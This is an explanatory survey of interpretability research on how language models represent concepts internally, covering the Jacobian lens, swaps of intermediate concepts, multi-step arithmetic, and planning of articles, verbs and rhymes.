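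The Chinese antonym prompt shows the same problem. The Jacobian lens and the logit lens show "opposite", then "big" or "large", then the Chinese answer. The tuned lens already shows the Chinese answer at much earlier layers, probably because it is trained to predict the final output. All three lenses can only describe a state as a list of tokens, most of which belong to a particular language. A concept that belonged to no language would still look English if the closest match were an English word.

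Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, avoided some of these problems by patching states instead of converting them into words. They found passages that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another. They then copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. Their main model was a 34-layer version of Google's Gemma 3.

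When the successful prompt asked for an English translation, copying its state at layer 15 or 16 switched most outputs to English. A state from an unrelated passage worked just as well, so the patch transferred a tendency to write English but not the passage's content. Content began to transfer only at layer 17, and the choice of a specific language other than English took effect around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models, from the Qwen and Llama families.

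An English signal that appears before the content, and doesn't depend on it, looks more like a default setting for the output than an English word for the concept. But the signal doesn't show what form the content takes when it arrives one layer later. In the reading-comprehension test, for example, copying the state from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying a state from a different question left accuracy near chance. The state from the same question carried the answer, but because the questions were multiple-choice, it may have carried only the letter A, B, C or D.

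Wendler and colleagues had already suggested a middle position for Llama-2, in which the model may use a shared space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, without first translating anything into English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar view, in which the most common language in the training data, usually English, gives the shared space its structure.

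Comparisons between models partly support this account. When Bayazit and colleagues had models translate between two languages other than English, Llama-2 still gave considerable probability to English words in its intermediate layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23, which is more multilingual, and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. However, *Separating Syntax from Language* cites research in which models developed shared representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in their training data. Both findings could be true if training on several languages produces shared concepts and the mix mainly determines which language's words lie closest to them.

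## Intermediate ideas that never appear in the text

In the antonym experiments, the model formed a concept of largeness and then wrote a word for it straight away. Other questions call for a concept that the model never writes. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would first work out that the state is Texas, but the word "Texas" appears neither in the question nor in the answer, "Austin". A model could also work out the state first, or it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

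In March 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the intermediate step and an association between the two cities.

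Tracing a circuit like this takes a lot of work for each question. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a less laborious method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it to many questions. The J-lens also revealed the English word "big" behind a Chinese answer.

### How the Jacobian lens works

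To produce its list of words, the J-lens estimates how the model's output would change if its internal state changed slightly.

Suppose researchers nudge the state h at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer state at that position and, through attention, at later positions. If the nudge is small, doubling it roughly doubles the change, so a matrix can describe the relationship. This matrix is the Jacobian:

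∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), where t′ ≥ t

Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues computed the effects for a thousand passages of 128 tokens, then averaged over the passages, the starting positions t and the affected positions t′. The result is one matrix per layer:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

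To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ), which estimates what the state contributes to the final layer. They then process the result as the model processes its real final state, by rescaling it, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W and converting the scores into probabilities.

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Each row of the product W · J(ℓ) is a J-lens vector, a direction in the model's state that corresponds to one token. Researchers can add or remove these vectors to change what a state represents.

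Averaging over many passages separates a concept from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose that strengthening a representation of spiders always raises the score for "spider" by 1. In a question about legs, it also raises the score for "8" by 3, because later layers look up the number of legs. A Jacobian from that question alone would rank "8" above "spider". If only one passage in a thousand is about legs, the average effect on "8" is 0.003, while the average effect on "spider" is still 1.

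The logit lens leaves out J(ℓ) and detects only the likely next token. Neel Nanda, who replicated some of these experiments, gives an example of what this can miss in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it may retrieve "basketball" immediately, although that is unlikely to be the next word. The J-lens can detect "basketball" because it also counts effects on later words, and Nanda attributes most of its measured advantage over the logit lens to this.

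The tuned lens often skips the intermediate steps, as it did with the Chinese antonym. On one question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then give its colour, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network. Like the J-lens, the logit lens eventually showed "Mars", but it produced meaningless fragments in earlier layers.

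### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In its middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state at every position. If a state contains 5 units of the spider vector and 1 unit of the ant vector, the swap adds

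4 × (ant vector − spider vector)

and leaves everything else as it was. The model then answers "6".

The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions that each need one unspoken intermediate step, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random alternative from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

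A swap could succeed even if the model never reasoned about an animal. If the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of the vector for "6", swapping them changes the answer directly. In that case, swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers should start to work at the same depth. But the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number.

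Nanda considered a similar alternative for countries and capitals. A model might combine a general idea of Frenchness with a request for a capital and produce "Paris" without first identifying France as the country. He thought the difference in depth was evidence against this too, because a shared idea of Frenchness should make both swaps about equally effective.

Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the intermediates without using the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the model's states over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split each resulting vector into the closest match they could make from 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights, and the remainder.

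"J-space" is the researchers' term for the part of a state that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce. In this experiment, it held only about 10–15% of the variance in each concept's vector, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the rest of the vector. When the researchers swapped the rest while holding the concept's J-space part at its original value throughout the network, the success rate fell to 6%. So swapping the rest had worked mostly by causing later layers to put the new concept into the J-space.

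The intermediate idea can also be an action. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 was given a series of choices ending in A, along with a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to choose A or B. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping these representations reversed the choice in both cases. Nanda found this example especially convincing because a model has no obvious reason to represent "repeat" or "switch" at that point except to make the decision. The same kind of swap works on a rhyme the model has not yet written.

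### One concept, several questions

A concept should be useful for more than one question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a model answering questions about the capital, language, continent and currency of France. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the model's J-space, the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The researchers made the same edit each time, so the model must have used a common representation of the country for all four answers.

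In a larger version of this test, Gurnee and colleagues used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Success varied widely by category. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, some of the time with months, seldom with animals, and never with number words at normal strength.

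The researchers could partly predict these failures. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, as number words were. Either the model works with small numbers somewhere else, or it represents them in the J-space along directions that don't match the words for them.

Opus 4.5 correctly completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing any steps. The J-lens shows 21 at the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 in the last few layers. To check this order without the J-lens, the researchers added the difference between the model's average states for two numbers, one layer at a time. Changing each intermediate result affected the answer at about the depth where the J-lens had shown it.

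In Sonnet 4.5, they also inserted the same wrong number at two different steps:

- Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7.
- Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.

The model carried out the remaining steps on the inserted 63. If the 63 had simply pushed it towards a particular output, both swaps would have led to the same answer. The model also had a representation of "doubled", and replacing this with "tripled" gave 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, and only its result appears there.

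Models can calculate in this way while writing about something else. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, before the last layers showed the rest of the word. This is close to what LeCun thinks language models lack, an idea that develops separately from the words the model is writing. But here the researchers only read the model's internal state, without altering it, and mentioning the calculation in the prompt had almost the same effect as asking the model to concentrate on it.

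### Information that the model uses but is not ready to say

Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Sonnet 4.5's word for "hello", but not the language it wrote in. The same swap changed the famous author it named in the passage's language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the country's old currency from the peseta to the franc. The model still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish passage.

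The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all of these tasks, whether or not the swap affected the answer. So the model may not use a concept in a particular task, even if the J-lens can detect that concept and the model uses it in other situations.

In the opposite case, the model uses information that the J-lens can't detect, such as line length. Earlier research on Claude had found that the model tracks the number of characters in a line to predict where the line will break. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with regular line breaks. When the model only had to continue the passage, the J-lens showed essentially no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

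When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-lens. In one passage, the swap changed the model's answer from "46" to "65". They also asked for the first letter of the count, so the model had to work out the number but not write it. The J-lens then showed numbers at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", as in "sixty".

The model clearly represents the count in all three tasks, but it seems to convert it into a form linked to number words only when a question requires it. Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model uses the J-space for flexible tasks, in which it has to pass a concept to whatever operation the prompt calls for, but can bypass it in well-practised tasks. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. If their account is right, an empty J-lens reading is weak evidence that a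 model lacks a concept.

### Where the J-space matters in the network

The J-lens gives readable results only in part of the network. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its word lists are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they show concepts related to the task, and the same words often stay near the top across several neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, they mainly show the next token.

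The early noise might be a fault in the J-lens, because the average Jacobian has to span more layers when it starts near the bottom. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries and put the result at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". They then measured how close each layer's state was to its state for each country alone. In early layers, the state changed gradually as they adjusted the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This suggests that the model itself changes at that depth, even if the J-lens also misses something in earlier layers.

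The swaps show that the model responds to concepts that researchers insert. To see how much the model normally relies on the J-space, the researchers also removed the J-space's contents. At each token, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, but kept those for words the model was already likely to write next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to almost zero.

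The model kept many other abilities. It classified the sentiment of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5, whose J-space was intact. On ordinary text, the deletions usually had little effect on the model's prediction of the next word. Where they mattered, the prediction often depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as a botanist's nationality.

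The model also did worse on school maths problems without its J-space, but the drop was much smaller when it could write out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them internally. If so, written reasoning can partly replace the J-space, and a model depends more on the J-space when it writes no intermediate steps.

### Concepts or unspoken words?

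The J-lens can describe a state only in tokens, so its lists would contain words even if the model's concepts were unrelated to words. A sceptic could argue that the swaps act on vectors for words, and that the model may only be preparing to output "spider".

But preparing to say "spider" would not explain the answer "8". The model uses the representation to look up a fact about the animal. Another experiment more clearly separates the concept from the tendency to say its name. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 prompts that hinted at something, such as a trip with "croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower". They asked the model to name either the country or a different one.

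The researchers then deleted the vector for "France" early in the range of layers where the J-lens works. The model could still name France, but when it had to avoid France, it failed about five times as often. Deleting the vector in later layers only made the model less likely to say "France" in either case. The earlier representation therefore helped the model avoid the word. Deleting a different country's vector had a smaller effect, so general damage to the model's processing can't explain the whole result.

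The lists also suggest that the model can represent a category that no single word in the list names. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few more animals, it showed nearly all 80 animals on the list, including those the model had not reached. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. The researchers think the animal names together represent the category. It seems unlikely that the model was preparing to say dozens of animals.

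The more serious limitation is that many concepts don't have a single-token name. For a scenario involving blackmail, the J-lens shows only "black", and for photosynthesis it shows "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built vectors for longer words by averaging the model's states just before each word appeared in many passages. Using these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, while swapping only the first tokens of the two names did not.

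*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to five open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B. Replacing a concept made of several tokens raised the intended answer in 28% to 61% of trials, depending on the model and the version of the lens. Adding the new concept without removing the old one worked nearly as well in most of the models. A successful swap therefore doesn't by itself show that the model relied on the original concept, since a strong enough addition can steer the answer even if it didn't.

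A list of concepts also doesn't show how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a thought about how many legs a spider has or about eight spiders on someone's legs, and the J-lens would give the same list for both. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests whether the J-space records which concept plays which role. In its three open models, moderate-strength swaps changed the probability of the intended answer by less than half a percentage point, so the researchers had to use full swaps.

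A representation of France meets the definition of a concept used here, and is more than an unspoken word, if it works for questions about capitals, currencies and languages and also helps the model avoid naming France. It may still lie close to the word "France" in the model's internal space. The evidence is much weaker for ideas that take a whole phrase or sentence to express.

### Results on other models

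Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the multilingual results and a test in which the model has to recognise a misspelled word. Qwen could hold a concept in mind on request to some extent, and swaps had a weak effect on what it reported thinking of. Its layers fell into less distinct bands than Claude's. The arithmetic experiment failed, and Nanda said this might be due to the model's more limited abilities or to a mistake by his team.

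The questions with an intermediate step gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate sometimes changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspected that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. Many involved pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be so similar that swapping the countries partly swaps the capitals. So this experiment can't show whether Qwen used a real intermediate step or the simple association that the depth test seemed to rule out in Claude.

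Wang and Reid (2026) also applied the J-lens to Qwen in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, asking the model what the largest land animal eats. Related words that did not appear in its reply were absent from the J-space in the first 20 of its 64 layers but present in the middle layers. This fits the layer bands in Claude. It doesn't resolve Nanda's objection, because a word can be readable in the J-space without affecting the answer.

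Some Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary stand for whole phrases, including several that mean "what does this mean?" Nanda's team also found that the J-lens showed these tokens after ambiguous text, such as the line "the drummer boy marched in line" followed by an unexpected line break, which suggests a poem or a song. The words "song" or "poem" appeared in the J-lens soon afterwards. When the researchers added text that made the meaning clear, the Chinese phrases were much less common.

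Normally, Qwen recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When the researchers steered it away from the Chinese phrases, it was more likely to miss the pun and once praised the egg's nutritional value. If Nanda's interpretation is right, the model was representing a question about the text, which is more abstract than a country or an animal. But the results are preliminary. The team hand-picked prompts where the phrases were prominent, and deleting the phrases had little effect.

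Other work shows that the J-space doesn't always contain the information a model uses. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the relevant part of a model's state reduced its acceptance rate from 47% to zero. Replacing only the J-space part left the rate between 45% and 47%, even with up to 200 J-lens vectors, while replacing only the remainder reduced it to zero. A random change of the same size had a much smaller effect, so the remainder contained something specific that the model was using.

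Gurnee and colleagues found the reverse for questions with an intermediate step. Both results could be right if models keep some decisive information in a form not tied to words, as Claude does with line lengths. Researchers therefore need to test the J-space separately for each kind of task.

### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Nanda says the best models can do two or three steps of arithmetic in a single forward pass. The calculation with 21, 42 and 49 has three steps, and each needs the result of the one before. By comparison, the early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested in 2023 often failed at sums like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, where a model could do the two multiplications at the same time. One solved problem shows that Opus 4.5 can do three steps in a single forward pass, but not how reliably.

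The depth of the network limits how many more steps can follow. In that calculation, 21 did not reach the top of the J-lens list until 71% of the layers had run, and 42 took about another 8%. At that rate, perhaps three steps could follow 21, though the model also needs the last few layers to produce a word. This is a rough estimate from one problem, since some operations may take fewer layers and a model can run independent ones in parallel.

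A model can do less in one pass when it has competing demands. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to copy a sentence while solving a short arithmetic problem, the answer appeared near the top of the J-lens list in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to think about something else, such as citrus fruit. The model rarely represented both the answer and the other topic at the same token.

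Later tokens can use an intermediate result only after the model has formed it. In an antonym task in *MicroLens* (2026), replacing "undue" with "rural" inside Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. Before layer 18, the J-lens could not yet read the words at that position. From layer 21, changing the original word made no difference because the information had already reached later tokens. For another pair of words, the swap never worked, because the concept became readable only after this point.

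Some experimental models do more computation with a fixed number of layers by running the same layers several times before each token. Wang and Reid studied one called Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times. They gave it the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" and read its state with a version of the J-lens fitted to each round. The lens showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the first round and "Italy" in the second. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable from the second round onward, but the full answer settled only in the fourth.

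## Choosing "a" or "an" before a noun that has not been written

A model that works out "Texas" on the way to "Austin" uses an idea it never writes, but none of the words before "Austin" depend on that idea. English articles offer a small test of whether a later word can affect an earlier one, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows.

A natural way to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant", but the model has to write the article first. The meaning alone doesn't determine the article, since "a bookkeeper" would fit about as well. "An" is right only if the next word will start with a vowel sound, as "accountant" does. The test is therefore about when a model selects a word, and it reveals little about how abstract the model's concept of an accountant is.

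Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 prompts of this kind about professions and everyday objects, and gave them to models from the Qwen-3 family. They put a finished example before each prompt, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", so that the model would continue with an article and a noun. The intended noun takes "a" in 353 of the prompts and "an" in the other 105. They measured recall for each article, which is the share of prompts needing that article where the model predicted it.

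Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but recall for "an" depended on model size. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Recall for "an" then rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 at 14B.

When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smaller models usually wrote the intended noun, so finding the noun was not their main problem. When the researchers supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". A predictor that chose an article first and then a noun to fit it, as one could in the owl and cat example, would not produce such phrases.

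### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen traced the 14B model's features at the word "is" to find out how it produces "an". Active features for accounting activated others that raise the score of "accountant" or its first few letters. These in turn activated features that raise the score of "an". The accounting features are not specific to planning, since the model also uses them when it is only reading about accountants.

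The researchers then tested whether the noun features affect the article. On prompts that a model had answered correctly, setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely. On prompts that it had got wrong, multiplying them by five made the correct article much more likely. Both effects appeared almost entirely on "an" prompts. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help, although setting random features to zero occasionally did some harm.

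The effects are so uneven because "a" is much more common in English. Suppose a model's score for "a" starts 2 points ahead of its score for "an", and the accountant features add 3 points to "an". The model writes "an", but it switches to "a" if researchers remove those features. If the noun is "doctor", "a" is already ahead, so removing the doctor features leaves the article unchanged. A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% of these prompts right, so success on "a" prompts is very weak evidence of planning.

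Multiplying the features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these models can already use the noun to choose the article, but they often seem to activate it too weakly to do so. They had far fewer noun features active on the "an" prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. The two smallest models rarely had any active, while the 14B model had many whether it got the prompt right or wrong.

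### Could the noun raise "an" directly?

The accountant features might raise the score of "an" without the model using the noun to choose the article. If the vector they add to the residual stream happened to point partly towards "an", its score would rise as a side effect.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all other features at their original values. The noun features could then affect the output directly, but not by activating features for "an". The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the noun features now lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. So the noun features influence the article mostly through other features.

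In another experiment, the researchers strengthened the noun features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun, which is evidence for forward planning, but they seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The noun features apparently help the models choose between "a" and "an" only when something else in the sentence calls for an article.

### Could "an accountant" be a single unit?

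A model might also store "an accountant" as one word that takes several tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of a word, which hardly counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", and that "is 1 dog" is much less likely to be stored as a single unit.

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) looked for a direction in three small models' token vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They trained a classifier on regular cases like "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university", whose first letter suggests the wrong kind of sound. It classified all 41 exceptions correctly for Llama-3.2-3B, and nearly all of them for the other two models.

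They then created 500 artificial tokens whose vectors resembled those of real words, and varied only the vowel-sound component:

vector = base + α × d

Here d is the vowel-sound direction and α is the amount of it. The models were given a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", with each token in turn filling the blank, and asked to translate it into English. When α was low, they almost always wrote "a", and when it was high, they mostly wrote "an". The models had never seen these tokens in training, so they couldn't have stored a phrase containing any of them. The experiment shows that the models can apply the pattern to new words, but it doesn't show that they look ahead, because the invented noun was already in the prompt.

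Kim and Lee used Wikipedia text to test whether models look ahead. They trained a linear map to predict, from a model's state just before "a" or "an", its state one token later, when it was about to write the next word. In the late layers, the map's top five predictions included that word about 90% of the time. In the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, they included it 82% of the time, compared with 45% at randomly chosen places in the text.

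They also used the map to find the direction in the earlier state that corresponds to an upcoming vowel sound. Changing the state along that direction switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases in the small models and 86% in the 70B model. This worked only in late layers, where the choice of article may already be largely determined, so the direction could partly represent "an" itself. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments are better evidence that the noun influences the article, because they changed features that represent the noun.

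The three small models had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Qwen-3 1.7B is in the same size range, but it always wrote "a" in the accountant test. These results are compatible because Kim and Lee kept only passages in which the model had correctly predicted both the article and the next word. Their experiment shows how small models choose "an" when they succeed, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

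### Verbs, genders and measure words

In the verb test, a model has to complete sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The right verb depends on the answer to the subtraction, so the model has to use a number before writing it. This comes closer to testing a concept than the choice between "a" and "an" does, because the verb depends on a quantity rather than on how a word sounds.

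In Hanna and Ameisen's results, all the models did well when the answer called for "are". When it called for "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4B model did slightly worse than chance, and the 8B and 14B models were always right. The smaller models could do the subtraction but could not use the result one word earlier to choose the verb. They gave the correct number whichever verb the researchers supplied, even when this meant writing "there are 1 dog".

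When the 14B model was given an incorrect "is", it tended to write "1", even though that was the wrong answer. So the verb can also influence the number, and agreement between the two doesn't show which the model chose first. The interventions are more informative. Features for the number 1 activated features for "is", and setting the number features to zero or multiplying them changed the verb, though again only on "is" prompts.

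The Spanish test was less successful. Given "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is"), a model should write "el pulpo" ("the octopus"), with the masculine article. Recall for the feminine "la" never passed 0.6, and changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because few of them were active. Those that were active responded to the English word. This may be part of the problem, because grammatical gender belongs to the Spanish word *pulpo*, and a concept of an octopus shared across languages is not enough to determine the article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a simpler reason, that Qwen-3 is not very capable in Spanish.

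They also ran a small test in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Using ten sentences, they replaced the features for one sentence's noun with those for another's. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. When they allowed only direct effects, the change was about half as large. The noun therefore seems to have a larger direct effect on the measure word than "accountant" has on "an", perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

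Kim and Lee had more success with French and Italian, using models built for each language. Steering switched the article between *le* or *la* and *l'* in 75% of French cases, and between *un* and *uno* in 66% of Italian cases. These choices depend on the sound of the next word, as the choice between "a" and "an" does, so they don't test whether a model can anticipate gender.

### Changing the answer from within the question

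Maar and colleagues tested articles differently, by intervening while the model was still processing a question. They chose pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that strongly suggested one or the other. From these questions they built steering vectors, as they had for rhymes, and added them at a single token near the end of a new question, using the layer and position that worked best for each model. The best position was usually the last word of the question. For Llama and Qwen models, it was the question mark when either noun could be the answer, as in "What large mammal is endangered?"

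Steering made the target noun more common, and it shifted the articles in the expected direction in all 23 models tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. But when a question strongly suggested the other noun, steering produced the target noun much less often than questions written for that noun did. The models probably keep information about the answer in several places, so a change at one token can't fully replace it.

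The shift in articles is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. Every "elephant" question used to build the steering vector calls for "an", and every "whale" question calls for "a". The vector could therefore encode the article as well as the animal, and change each separately.

Maar and colleagues looked more closely at this kind of problem in a verb test with Gemma3 27B. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer beginning "Now there". Without steering, the model chose the right verb and number at least 97% of the time. The researchers then steered at the question mark, from 3 towards 1 or from 1 towards 3:

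| Steering | Switched to the target verb | Switched to the target number |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| From 1 to 3 | 52.8% | 0% |

On the question about the keys, steering towards 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. To test whether the change of verb had caused the change of number, the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". The steering vector therefore changed the model's representation of the answer itself on at least some questions.

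But the evidence for planning in this experiment comes from only ten test questions for each answer. If the question about the keys was one of them, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4% average. Steering from 1 to 3 also changed the verb in about half of cases but never produced a 3, so the model can choose "are" without representing the number that follows.

### How far ahead the models look

In all these tests, the model writes only one word before the word it has anticipated. Maar and colleagues intervened several tokens before the noun, but most of the tokens in between came from the prompt, so the model didn't have to choose them to suit the noun.

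The models also do not seem to have a general ability to make earlier words fit later ones. Hanna and Ameisen compared the Qwen-3 models with versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. These base models were slightly better at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is", perhaps because instruction training includes a lot of mathematics. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry information about a coming rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions.

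The vowel-sound direction also has narrow effects. Changing an invented noun's vowel-sound component reliably switched the article, but when Kim and Lee asked models directly whether the noun began with a vowel sound, the same change had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answer. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn each kind of agreement separately, starting with the kinds that are common in the training text and most improve their predictions.

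## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model needs to look only one word ahead to choose "an" before "accountant". Rhyming couplets can show whether models look further ahead. The second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the first line and makes sense, and a writer who leaves that word until last may find that nothing fits. A model could start the line without a rhyme in mind and look for one only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads up to it.

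### "Rabbit" before the line begins

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated both. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the right sound and the right meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

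The researchers then suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the last word of the line changed only when that token was the line break.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without a comparison. This result meets both conditions for latent planning.

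To test this more widely, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme, but the model still wrote a sensible line ending in it.

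In another published example, injecting the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending "like a timid hare". A feature that stood only for the word "rabbit" or its sound would be unlikely to do that, so this one probably represents the animal as well. If so, the model's plan can include a meaning apart from the word.

The 70% figure measures how the model responds to a plan that researchers insert, not how often the model plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some of these features, or the model may sometimes improvise.

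### Changing the word but keeping the rhyme

A later experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light".

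In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda takes this as a sign that the model represents the word it will end on and then works out which word would most naturally come before it. He is more cautious about experiments in which a steered model writes a long text, because a single word produced by steering can influence everything after it. That is hardly a problem here, since the swap changed the very next word, from "coming" to "morning".

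The swap changed which rhyming word the model was heading for but not the sound it had to match, since "fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night". The same is true of "rabbit" and "habit". However, the Sonnet result is only one couplet, and the word that changed comes directly before the rhyme. The model had "fight" available from the start of the line, but the experiment shows it using the word only one step ahead, as with "an accountant".

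Nanda's team could not reproduce the poetry result on Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, he says the cause could be a mistake by his team or the model's weaker abilities. The team built its J-lens from 25 passages instead of a thousand, but that is probably not the cause, because Anthropic found in its tests that ten work almost as well.

Given a verse whose third line ended in "stays", Qwen added a rhyming line ending in "days". When the team steered it away from the Chinese phrases that mean "what does this mean?", it wrote a line ending in "eyes" instead. The team chose this example by hand, but it suggests that Qwen has to recognise a text as verse before it tries to rhyme. Qwen may then improvise the rhyme, or plan it in a form that the J-lens can't detect, such as a sound that doesn't belong to any one word.

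### Improvising the same couplet

A model can also rhyme with the carrot line without any sign of planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

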